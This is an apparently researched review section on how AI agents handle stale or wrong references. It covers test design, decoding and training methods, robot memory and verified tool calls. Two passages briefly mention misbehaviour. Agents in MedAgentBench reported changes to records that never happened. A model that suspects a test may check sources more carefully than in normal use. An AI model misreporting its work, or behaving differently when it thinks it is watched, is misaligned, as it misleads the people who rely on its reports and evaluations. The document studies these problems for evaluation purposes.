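A test should vary the reliability and age of its references separately. If every wrong reference is old and every right one is new, a model can score perfectly by checking only the dates. The test should therefore include old references that are still right, new ones that are wrong, and some that become outdated during the task. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) tests this last case by changing a file just after the agent reads it. Barua and colleagues made a source harder to read, which is different from making it less accurate.

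Researchers also need to ask each question without the reference, as Zhang and colleagues did in their tool experiment, to see what the agent would have answered anyway. This gives a fair upper limit, since a model that can answer 60% of questions unaided cannot be expected to beat 60% when every reference is wrong. Some studies, such as *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), keep only the questions a model can answer unaided, which makes overreliance easier to identify but removes the cases in which the agent should give up a mistaken belief. A better design also keeps the questions the model cannot answer unaided and reports the two groups separately.

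Even with this condition, a preference for one answer can look like trust in a source. *The Illusion of Grounding* (Basavaraj and Chandel, 2026) controlled for this with reversed pairs. For example, one item might show a bus labeled as a truck in the text, and its partner would show a truck labeled as a bus. LLaVA-1.6 followed the text in both items in 40.9% of pairs. In another 40.6%, it gave the same answer both times, so it followed the text once and the image once.

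A test needs cases without conflict because an agent could otherwise do well by distrusting every reference. CMC-Bench includes cases in which both sources are right. A thorough test would add apparent conflicts, such as two documents about different people with the same name.

The test should also measure whether the agent checks a reference without being asked. Asking it directly to verify the same fact then shows how well it could have done, as in *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) and Phukan and colleagues' paired questions.

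Graders should inspect what the agent changed and score that as well as its stated answer. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) found that MedAgentBench, a test with simulated medical records, scored agents' messages and reported that their changes had succeeded, although no record had changed.

An agent should be able to abstain when the evidence does not settle the question. Pham and Tran's scoring gives one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer, and gives zero for abstaining. An answer with probability p of being right therefore scores p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average, so the agent should abstain unless p is more than one half. If a wrong answer loses nine points instead of one, the threshold rises to 90%.

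Abstaining should earn credit only where it is justified. In the ClashEval questions, 89% of the documents contained planted errors. One memory-based method had the best score on these questions with Llama, partly because it abstained on 62% of them. On the unaltered documents, however, it scored 53.9 points below Pham and Tran's own system. Graders should also count abstentions separately from invented answers, because a single error rate would hide the difference. In Catapang's test, Qwen3-VL-4B abstained in 31.7% of conflicts, while Gemma-3n-E2B invented an unsupported answer in 51.9%.

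### Is the agent's confidence accurate?

An agent that weighs harms needs to know how likely it is to be right. It is *calibrated* if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. When Basavaraj and Chandel degraded the evidence or made it misleading, the average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 16 to 30 percentage points across their four models.

Calibration does not replace sensitivity, because a model can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing correct references from incorrect ones. For example, if half of the references in a test are correct, a model that gives every reference a 50% chance of being correct is perfectly calibrated.

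Calibration also depends on how often the references are right. When model B rejects a reference in the balanced test, it is right in 80 of 105 cases, or 76%. When 95% of references are right, its rejections are right in only 80 of 555 cases, or 14%, so a confidence of 76%, which would be correct in the balanced test, would be far too high.

Pham and Tran had a similar problem with their own system. On GRACE, its confidence was off by an average of about three percentage points with Qwen and five with Llama. On ClashEval with Llama, its confidence averaged 49%, but only 18% of its answers were right. They attribute this overconfidence to training on database facts, which differ from ClashEval's passages.

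### Artificial conflicts and outdated answers

Artificial conflicts may be easier to spot than real ones. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) compared two artificial datasets, CounterFact and ConflictQA, with DRUID, which uses real web documents. CounterFact, the simpler of the artificial datasets, has short texts that often repeat the claim word for word, and these texts were much less predictable to the models than real ones. Conflicts were also more common in the artificial datasets. Llama 3.1 8B's own answer conflicted with 97% of CounterFact's supporting texts and 71% of ConflictQA's opposing texts, compared with 58% of DRUID's supporting texts. The 58% is still high, but it leaves out the many search results that took no clear side.

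A model may detect the editing instead of judging the evidence, as Lambert and Hays's map-only network did. Researchers can check for this by withholding the observation. If the model still identifies which references are wrong, it must be using signs of editing or its own prior knowledge. Researchers can instead collect real mistakes. Huang and colleagues took false claims from Reddit posts, and human reviewers checked that authoritative sources supported the right answers.

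The answer key can also become outdated. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared five popular question sets with information found online in July 2025. Between 24% and 64% of the answers to time-sensitive questions appeared out of date. One set still gave China as the world's most populous country, so a model that answered India would be marked wrong. Models were penalised for up-to-date answers on between 8% and 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the model and the set. These figures are approximate because only about 90% of the automatically retrieved answers matched the evidence in a manual check.

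An outdated answer key is especially harmful in a test of deference, because it can reverse the labels and count a justified rejection as an error. Each answer should have a date, and someone should recheck it before every new round of tests. Using a language model as the grader doesn't remove the problem. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) points out that the grader may also have to choose between its own answer and the key.

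A model that suspects a test may check its sources more carefully than it would in ordinary use, which would make its score too high. The effect of Kanaan and colleagues' rating question shows how easily a cue can change behaviour, although it does not show that the models suspected anything. Frequent contradictions are another possible cue, because an agent that finds one in every file has good reason to think somebody planted them. Researchers can make the test less obvious by scattering a few conflicts among many ordinary tasks, with the reference still right in about half of the conflicts. They can also compare the results with records of the agent's real work, where nobody planted the conflicts.

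## How can better judgement be trained or built in?

Developers can change how a model chooses its words, train it further, or redesign the software around it. These changes improve judgement only if the agent gets better at telling right references from wrong ones. Many methods instead make it follow all references more often, or all of them less often.

### Amplifying the document

*Context-aware decoding* (CAD) makes a model rely more on a document without extra training. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the problem CAD addresses. A LLaMA model read that Argentina had won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but still answered that the team had won twice.

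At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. CAD runs the model both with and without the document and combines the two scores:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with document − α × score without document

The number α sets the strength of the adjustment, and zero gives ordinary decoding. Suppose that "two" and "three" are the only possible answers. Without the document, the model gives "three" a probability of 10%, or odds of 1/9. With the document, the probability rises to 40%, or odds of 2/3, so the model still prefers "two". If α is 1, the formula squares the odds with the document and divides by the odds without it:

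(2/3)² / (1/9) = 4

The model now gives "three" a probability of 80%.

Shi and colleagues tested CAD on Longpre and colleagues' passages with swapped names. It raised the share of questions for which LLaMA-30B gave the passage's answer from 9.6% to 37.7%. CAD also raised the score on unaltered passages, from 23.8% to 34.0%. But all these tests counted following the supplied text as correct, so they couldn't detect overreliance on it.

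Suppose a newer model has correctly learned that the number of wins is three, but the document mistakenly gives it as four. If the probabilities are the same as before, the model without CAD still gives the right answer a probability of 60% and the wrong one 40%. With CAD, the probability of the wrong answer rises to 80%, because the formula doesn't account for whether the document is right.

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, show that CAD and several later methods are settings of a single dial, τ:

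log-odds = (1 − τ) × log-odds without document + τ × log-odds with document

At a setting of 0 the model ignores the document, and at 1 it uses the document normally. Settings in between give a result between its predictions with and without the document. CAD uses a setting of 1 + α, which pushes the result past the prediction with the document, with no limit on how far. If the document has already misled the model, any setting above 1 makes the error worse. Such settings can also make answers too long or too short, because the formula amplifies the document's effect on when the model stops writing.

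Pham and Tran tested Llama 3.1 8B on 267 questions that it could answer correctly on its own, but gave it wrong facts. It answered wrongly in 19.9% of cases with a plain prompt and 47.9% with context-aware decoding (CAD). It was right in only 11% to 13% of cases with either method, so CAD mostly turned abstentions into wrong answers.

### Can decoding adapt to each case?

CAD can also make a correct answer wrong, even when the document supports that answer. Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, asked a model who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The model correctly answered Michael Gambon without the passage, which also named Gambon. With CAD, it answered Richard Harris, the first actor.

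This can happen because CAD favours answers whose probability rises by a large factor. Suppose the passage lowers Gambon's probability from 95% to 90% and raises Harris's from 0.1% to 5%. With α at 1, each answer's weight is the square of its probability with the passage, divided by its probability without it. Gambon gets 0.81 / 0.95, or about 0.85, and Harris gets 0.0025 / 0.001, or 2.5. Harris therefore gets the higher weight, even though his probability was low both with and without the passage.

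Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) reduced this problem in *AdaCAD* by making the adjustment smaller when the two predictions are similar. They reported an average gain of 14 percentage points over a fixed adjustment on six sets of questions. However, AdaCAD still amplifies the document's influence when the document is wrong, and it did even worse than CAD in Pham and Tran's test with wrong facts.

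Tao and Agrawal's method instead drops the document when it barely changes the prediction and the model is already confident. It then uses the model's prediction without the document, unchanged, which kept Gambon as the answer. When the document changes the prediction a lot and leaves the model confident, the method follows the document, so it offers little protection against a convincing falsehood.

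Jiang and colleagues compare a model's confidence with and without the document. If the document makes the model more confident, their method amplifies the document's influence on the answer. Otherwise, it blends the predictions made with and without the document. They tested this on questions that each model could answer unaided, adding a document that supported a wrong answer. The new method gave the right answer 16% to 33% of the time, depending on the model, compared with less than 6% for existing methods. It still failed on most questions, and if a fluent but false document makes a model more confident, the method amplifies the error.

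These methods need two predictions for every token. *Adaptive Contrastive Decoding in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Handling Noisy Contexts* (2024) reports that CAD takes twice as much computing time as ordinary decoding. Developers also need the model's scores, which many commercial services don't provide. Tao and Agrawal could not run their method on two GPT-5 models for this reason.

### Training on altered documents

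*Fine-tuning*, or training an existing model further on chosen examples, can teach the model how to treat different kinds of documents. KAFT, a method introduced in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (Li, Rawat and colleagues, 2022), teaches a model to favour a relevant passage over its own memory, and its memory over an irrelevant passage. *DisentQA* (Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues, 2022) teaches a model to give two answers, one from the passage and one from memory. The table shows what each method trains the model to answer.

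| Passage in the training example | KAFT | DisentQA: from passage | DisentQA: from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the true answer | True answer | True answer | True answer |
| Altered to support a false answer | False answer | False answer | True answer |
| Irrelevant or missing | The model's answer before this training | "Unanswerable" | True answer |

One of KAFT's altered passages moves the meeting that dissolved the Warsaw Pact from Hungary to Russia, and the model has to answer "Russia". After this training, the largest PaLM model followed altered passages 24 times as often as after ordinary fine-tuning, and avoided taking answers from irrelevant passages six times as often.

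Li and colleagues also found one reason models learn to ignore documents. Many training sets pair a question with a passage that doesn't contain the answer but still require the model to produce it, so the model learns to answer without the passage. A mid-sized PaLM model trained on such data followed altered passages 15% of the time. Cleaner data raised that figure, even though the model never trained on altered passages. It rose to 33% with KAFT's treatment of irrelevant passages, and to 52% when the researchers also removed the question set with the most mismatched passages.

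KAFT trains a model to judge whether a passage is relevant, but not whether it is true. When one passage was altered to place Roger Waters and David Gilmour in the Rolling Stones, a model without KAFT correctly answered Pink Floyd, while the KAFT model answered the Rolling Stones. Li and colleagues suggested extending the order of priority to several sources that differ in trustworthiness. That would help with sources whose quality is stable, but a fixed order could still rank an outdated record from a good source above a correct memory.

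DisentQA gives an answer from each source instead of choosing between them. When a passage had been altered, it correctly reported the passage's answer 84.9% of the time, compared with 66.8% after ordinary training. Its accuracy on unaltered passages fell by only about one point. A user who receives both answers can see that they conflict and look for more evidence.

The model's answer from memory still depends partly on the passage. Asked to name the guy on *Keeping Up with the Kardashians*, the model answered Scott Disick from memory when the passage named Jonathan Cheban. When the researchers replaced Cheban with Jason Momoa, its answer from memory changed to Kanye West. In 18% of the tests with altered passages, the answer from memory was identical to the answer from the passage, so a user would have seen no conflict.

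### Rewarding a correct memory

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a question several times, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. A common version, GRPO, compares each attempt's score with the average for that question. But if the reference document is false and every attempt follows it, all the attempts score zero, so none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the question.

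*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) describes Knowledgeable-R1, a training method in which the model attempts questions both with and without a retrieved document. The reward depends on whether the final answer is correct. If an answer from memory is correct, training makes the model more likely to give that answer when the document is present. The method also trains the model to answer well from the document and from memory alone.

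Suppose the model makes four attempts with a false document, all wrong, and four from memory, three of them right. The average reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is 0.48. Each attempt's *advantage* is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. The right answers get about +1.3 and the wrong ones about −0.8, so the model now has a training signal.

Retrieved documents usually help, so answers from memory often do worse during training, and the model could learn to stop answering from memory. To counter this, Knowledgeable-R1 multiplies the penalty for a bad answer from memory by a number between 0.01 and 1, which it adjusts during training. In one run this number fell to 0.01 within eight steps, which nearly removed the penalty.

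The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Qwen2.5-7B on questions that need several steps of reasoning.

| Method | Right passage | Wrong passage |
|---|---|---|
| No passage | 27.7% | 25.9% |
| Passage, no extra training | 65.7% | 13.5% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 72.0% | 24.9% |
| GRPO | 77.6% | 26.9% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 75.1% | 43.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, performance does not suffer when passages are right, but here Knowledgeable-R1 scored 2.5 points below GRPO. It also scored 29.4% on simple questions with wrong passages, lower than the 32.3% the untrained model scored with no passage.

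On one set of questions, the model's accuracy was 79.6% when its memory was right and the passage wrong, compared with 46.5% for GRPO. When its memory was wrong and the passage right, accuracy was 69.1%, compared with 72.2% for GRPO. The gain therefore does not come only from relying more on memory. In the terms of the previous section, the model became more sensitive to which source was right, and its bias shifted slightly towards memory.

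How much it learned depended on the share of wrong passages in training.

| Wrong passages in training | Accuracy with right passages | Accuracy with wrong passages |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72.1% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 73.8% | 29.3% |
| 50% | 75.1% | 43.9% |

The researchers argue that even the 1% version really learned to recognise unreliable passages, since it beat GRPO's 14.3%. But that lead is small, and the table shows the model needed many examples of wrong passages. A developer who trains only on documents as reliable as those in everyday use will probably get a model that does little to resist errors.

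### Making the conflict visible

DisentQA shows a user that two answers differ, but not why a model might prefer one. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, published in January, describe a system called TCR that calculates three scores before the model answers:

- how closely the question and document match in subject
- how consistent they are in their facts
- how likely the model is to be able to answer from memory

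Two programs that turn text into lists of numbers produce the first two scores. To train them, the researchers started with true statements and wrote a paraphrase, a contradiction and an unrelated sentence for each. One program learned to give contradictions numbers close to the original's, because the subject is the same, while the other learned to give them distant numbers, because the facts differ. TCR feeds all three scores to the language model along with the question and document.

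TCR detected conflicts with an F1 score of 84.3, compared with 79.1 for the next best method. With distracting text added to 30% of the input, its accuracy fell by 7.2 points, compared with 18.4 for a plain prompt. The paper also reports that misleading documents overrode the model's answer 29.3 percentage points less often with TCR.

A developer can inspect the scores after a mistake and see, for example, that TCR missed the contradiction. But the second score compares the document with the question, and a question such as "Who is the chief executive?" contains few facts to check. TCR also did badly in Pham and Tran's tests, which included both right and wrong facts. With Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 17.0 overall, compared with 27.5 for a plain prompt.

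Pham and Tran built a system that collects evidence about the model's memory separately. It prompts the model six times to recall information about the supplied facts and counts how often each statement recurs, because guesses tend to vary more than recalled information. A small network then estimates how likely each statement is to be true. The language model generates an answer from each source, and a selector chooses one or abstains.

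The operator also tells the selector what share of documents to expect to be correct. Suppose the evidence would give a document a 30% chance of being correct if half of all documents were correct. If the operator knows that 95% are correct, the odds rise by a factor of 19, from 0.43 to 8.1, and the chance rises to 89%. The same trained system can therefore rely more on a well-kept database than on a collection of web pages.

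This system scored 45.3 with Qwen and 35.0 with Llama, compared with 29.4 and 27.5 for the best existing methods. The advantage disappeared when the model didn't know the answer, because it had no useful memory to compare with the document. The system also depends on the operator's estimate of the documents' quality, and an estimate that is too high will bring back some of the overreliance.

### Why rewarding the document teaches obedience

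In May 2024 a search engine advised people to put glue in pizza sauce and to eat one rock a day. Pham and Tran point out that both answers were faithful to the pages it had retrieved, a forum joke and a satirical article. The early tests rewarded this kind of faithfulness, so they would have rated both answers as good.

Training can build the same standard into a model. *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaces the true answer in a passage with another and treats the replacement as the desired response. If every conflict in training works this way, the model can succeed by always copying the passage, as in the one-sided tests described earlier, without learning to judge whether the passage is right. If every conflicting passage were false, the model would learn to reject genuine updates.

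Users sometimes want a model to follow a document even where it is wrong. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract needs its actual terms, including any mistakes, and a model that silently corrected them would make the summary less useful. Altered passages are good training data for such tasks, but it is a mistake to use the same examples to teach a model what is true. Developers can separate the two tasks by wording the question differently, for example "What does this page give as the capital?" and "What is the capital?", and by rewarding a different answer to each.

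### A training mix that rewards judgement

Training data can teach judgement only if it varies which source is right and includes clues that help the model tell which one is. Suppose a model trains on an equal number of conflicts from two publishers. One publisher is right in 90% of its conflicts and the other in 20%, and the model's other evidence is right whenever the publisher is wrong. A model that always follows the publisher would be right 55% of the time, while one that follows the reliable publisher and otherwise uses its other evidence would be right 85% of the time. Without the publishers' names or any other clues, the model could not do better than 55%.

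The model should learn to judge publishers by their records rather than memorise their names. To teach this, researchers could invent publishers, supply their past results, and change which ones are reliable from one set of examples to the next. They should also vary documents' age independently of their accuracy and include cases without conflict.

The training mix could also include documents that agree only because one copied the other, and conflicts that the agent can settle only by looking again. When another look is needed, training should reward the agent for checking or abstaining. Each check should carry a small penalty so that the agent doesn't check everything.

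Models probably need training to use such clues, because reliability labels alone made little difference in Yang and colleagues' tool experiments. Knowledgeable-R1 showed that varying whether passages are right helps on its own. It is still unclear how much dates and publishers' records would add.

A model trained on an even mix of correct and wrong documents can act as if half of the documents it later receives are wrong. Developers would then have to correct for the real share of wrong documents, as Pham and Tran do with their selector, or state that share in the prompt and train the model on many different shares.

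### Recording what an agent knows and how it knows it

The simplest design improvement is to store each fact with its source, when it was observed, and whether anyone has confirmed it since. A model cannot use these details if the software discards them.

*HoloAgent-0* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory shared by several robots, in which every update is labelled with its location, its time and the robot that reported it. One robot can search for an object and another can fetch it, and the software can trace a bad entry to the robot that made it.

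Dating each note also lets an assistant trust it less as it ages. The assistant could expect a note that a user is visiting Lisbon to stay true for a week, and a note of the user's home city to stay true for five years. After a month, it should ask whether the user is still in Lisbon before recommending a restaurant there, but it can usually rely on the home city. These lifetimes are guesses, and if the user moves to another city next week, the home city note will be wrong long before the five years are up.

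A robot can treat every remembered object as unconfirmed. *LookPlanGraph* (Onishchenko, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) gives a household robot a map of rooms, furniture and movable objects. At the start of a task, the software marks every movable object as "unseen". If the robot remembers a cup on the kitchen table, it can look there first, but its instructions require it to confirm the position of any object it needs. When it looks, a vision-language model lists the objects in the camera image, and the software replaces the old entries for that place with that list.

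In simulated homes where objects had moved, this planner did better than planners that relied on a fixed map. When nothing had moved, it performed about as well as the others.

The check can fail if the vision-language model repeats details from its prompt instead of reporting what is in the image. LookPlanGraph's prompt lists the objects that were there before, with a warning that some may be gone. Vision-language models sometimes repeat false details from a request, as the waterlilies experiment showed, so it might be safer to have the model list the objects in the image without giving it the old list, then compare the two.

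*HoloAgent-0* also uses a camera to check remembered targets. If a target isn't visible from the remembered position, the robot turns to look around and reports the failure so that the software can correct its memory. Zhou and colleagues demonstrated this kind of object search on real robots but measured only mapping and navigation, so the benefit of the check is unknown.

A robot also has to delete objects from its map when they are no longer there. *DynaMem* (2024), a memory system for mobile robots, does this with depth measurements. Suppose the map has a chair two metres away, but the depth camera now measures a wall three metres away in the same direction. The camera could not see the wall through a solid chair, so the software removes the chair's points from the map. *DynaMem* reported a 70% success rate for picking up and delivering objects that had moved, compared with 30% for a system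 with a static map. The method depends on accurate depth readings and on the robot knowing its own position, so glass or a small position error could make it delete something that is still there.

### Checking the world before repeating an action

An agent's record of its own actions can also be wrong. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robotics, gives the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The closed gripper shows that the robot tried to pick up the cup, but the software should record success only after it has evidence that the cup is in the gripper.

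Software agents have the opposite problem when an action succeeds but its confirmation gets lost. Suppose an agent sends a payment and receives a timeout error. If it assumes the payment failed and tries again, the customer may pay twice.

In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) describe a software layer they built to check the current state when an action's result is unclear. The layer classifies the action as complete, incomplete or still uncertain, and retries it only if it is incomplete. Each request also carries an *idempotency key*, a label that lets a server recognise and ignore a repeated request.

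The check has to cover everything the action was supposed to do. For an invoice, it has to confirm the amount as well as the new row, because a partial failure could have created the row without the right amount.

The researchers tested this in a simulator with one Gemini Flash-Lite model and two tasks: activating a customer's account and recording an invoice. They ran each task 25 times with each method at three rates of simulated faults. The table shows the share of runs with a duplicated action, without and with the check.

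| Rate of faults | Customer task | Invoice task |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% → 0% | 32% → 0% |
| Medium | 44% → 16% | 52% → 16% |
| High | 72% → 20% | 76% → 20% |

The paper describes the reductions as significant in every setting, but its figures show this in only four of the six. The comparison may also make the problem look worse than it is in practice, because the unchecked agent was prompted to retry without looking and to leave out the keys.

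In a separate test, the researchers compared checking alone, checking followed by a retry if necessary, and retrying without a check. Checking alone succeeded in about 80% of runs and duplicated an action in 20%. With a retry added, success fell to 72% and duplication rose to 28%. Retrying without a check succeeded in 58% of runs and duplicated an action in 42%. Most of the benefit seems to come from the check, and a retry can introduce a new error.

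A check can return stale data. Many online databases take time to copy a change to all their servers, so an agent that looks immediately may not find a payment that went through. If the payment is missing, the agent should wait and look again. If the state is still unclear, it should ask a person before repeating anything expensive.

### What can training and design guarantee?

Training can help an agent choose correctly more often, but it can't guarantee the right choice in any particular case. A model that resists 80% of false passages in a test may fail on the next one, or on a kind of document that its training didn't include. But training is flexible, so a trained model can recognize satire, for example, even if no programmer wrote a rule for it.

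Some decoding methods come with proofs about the calculation, but these don't guarantee that the answer is true. Tao and Agrawal prove that if their method drops the document at every step, the model gives exactly the answer it would have given without the document, even if that answer is wrong.

Design can guarantee that certain steps happen. Software can reject a fact without a date, or prevent a robot from planning to pick up an object until the camera has confirmed it. If a server honours idempotency keys, repeated requests with the same key have at most one effect, whatever the model does. Duplicates still occurred in a fifth of the runs at the highest fault rate, so adding keys to requests was evidently not enough. Each guarantee holds only if every part it depends on works, including the camera, the server and the programmer's definition of success.

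These safeguards also cover only the problems that someone anticipated. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues had to write a separate check for each task, and an agent with hundreds of tools would need many more. A model that is forced to follow a routine can still reason poorly within it. The Estimate-Verify-Update routine for belief inertia helped far more when researchers trained agents to use it than when they only described it in the prompt.

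Whether to rely on enforced checks or trained judgement should depend on the action. Before an agent sends money, deletes a file or enters a closed lane, the software should enforce a check that the model can't skip. For a research question with dozens of web pages, nobody can write a rule for every conflict, so the agent has to rely mainly on trained judgement, using dates and origins attached to the pages.
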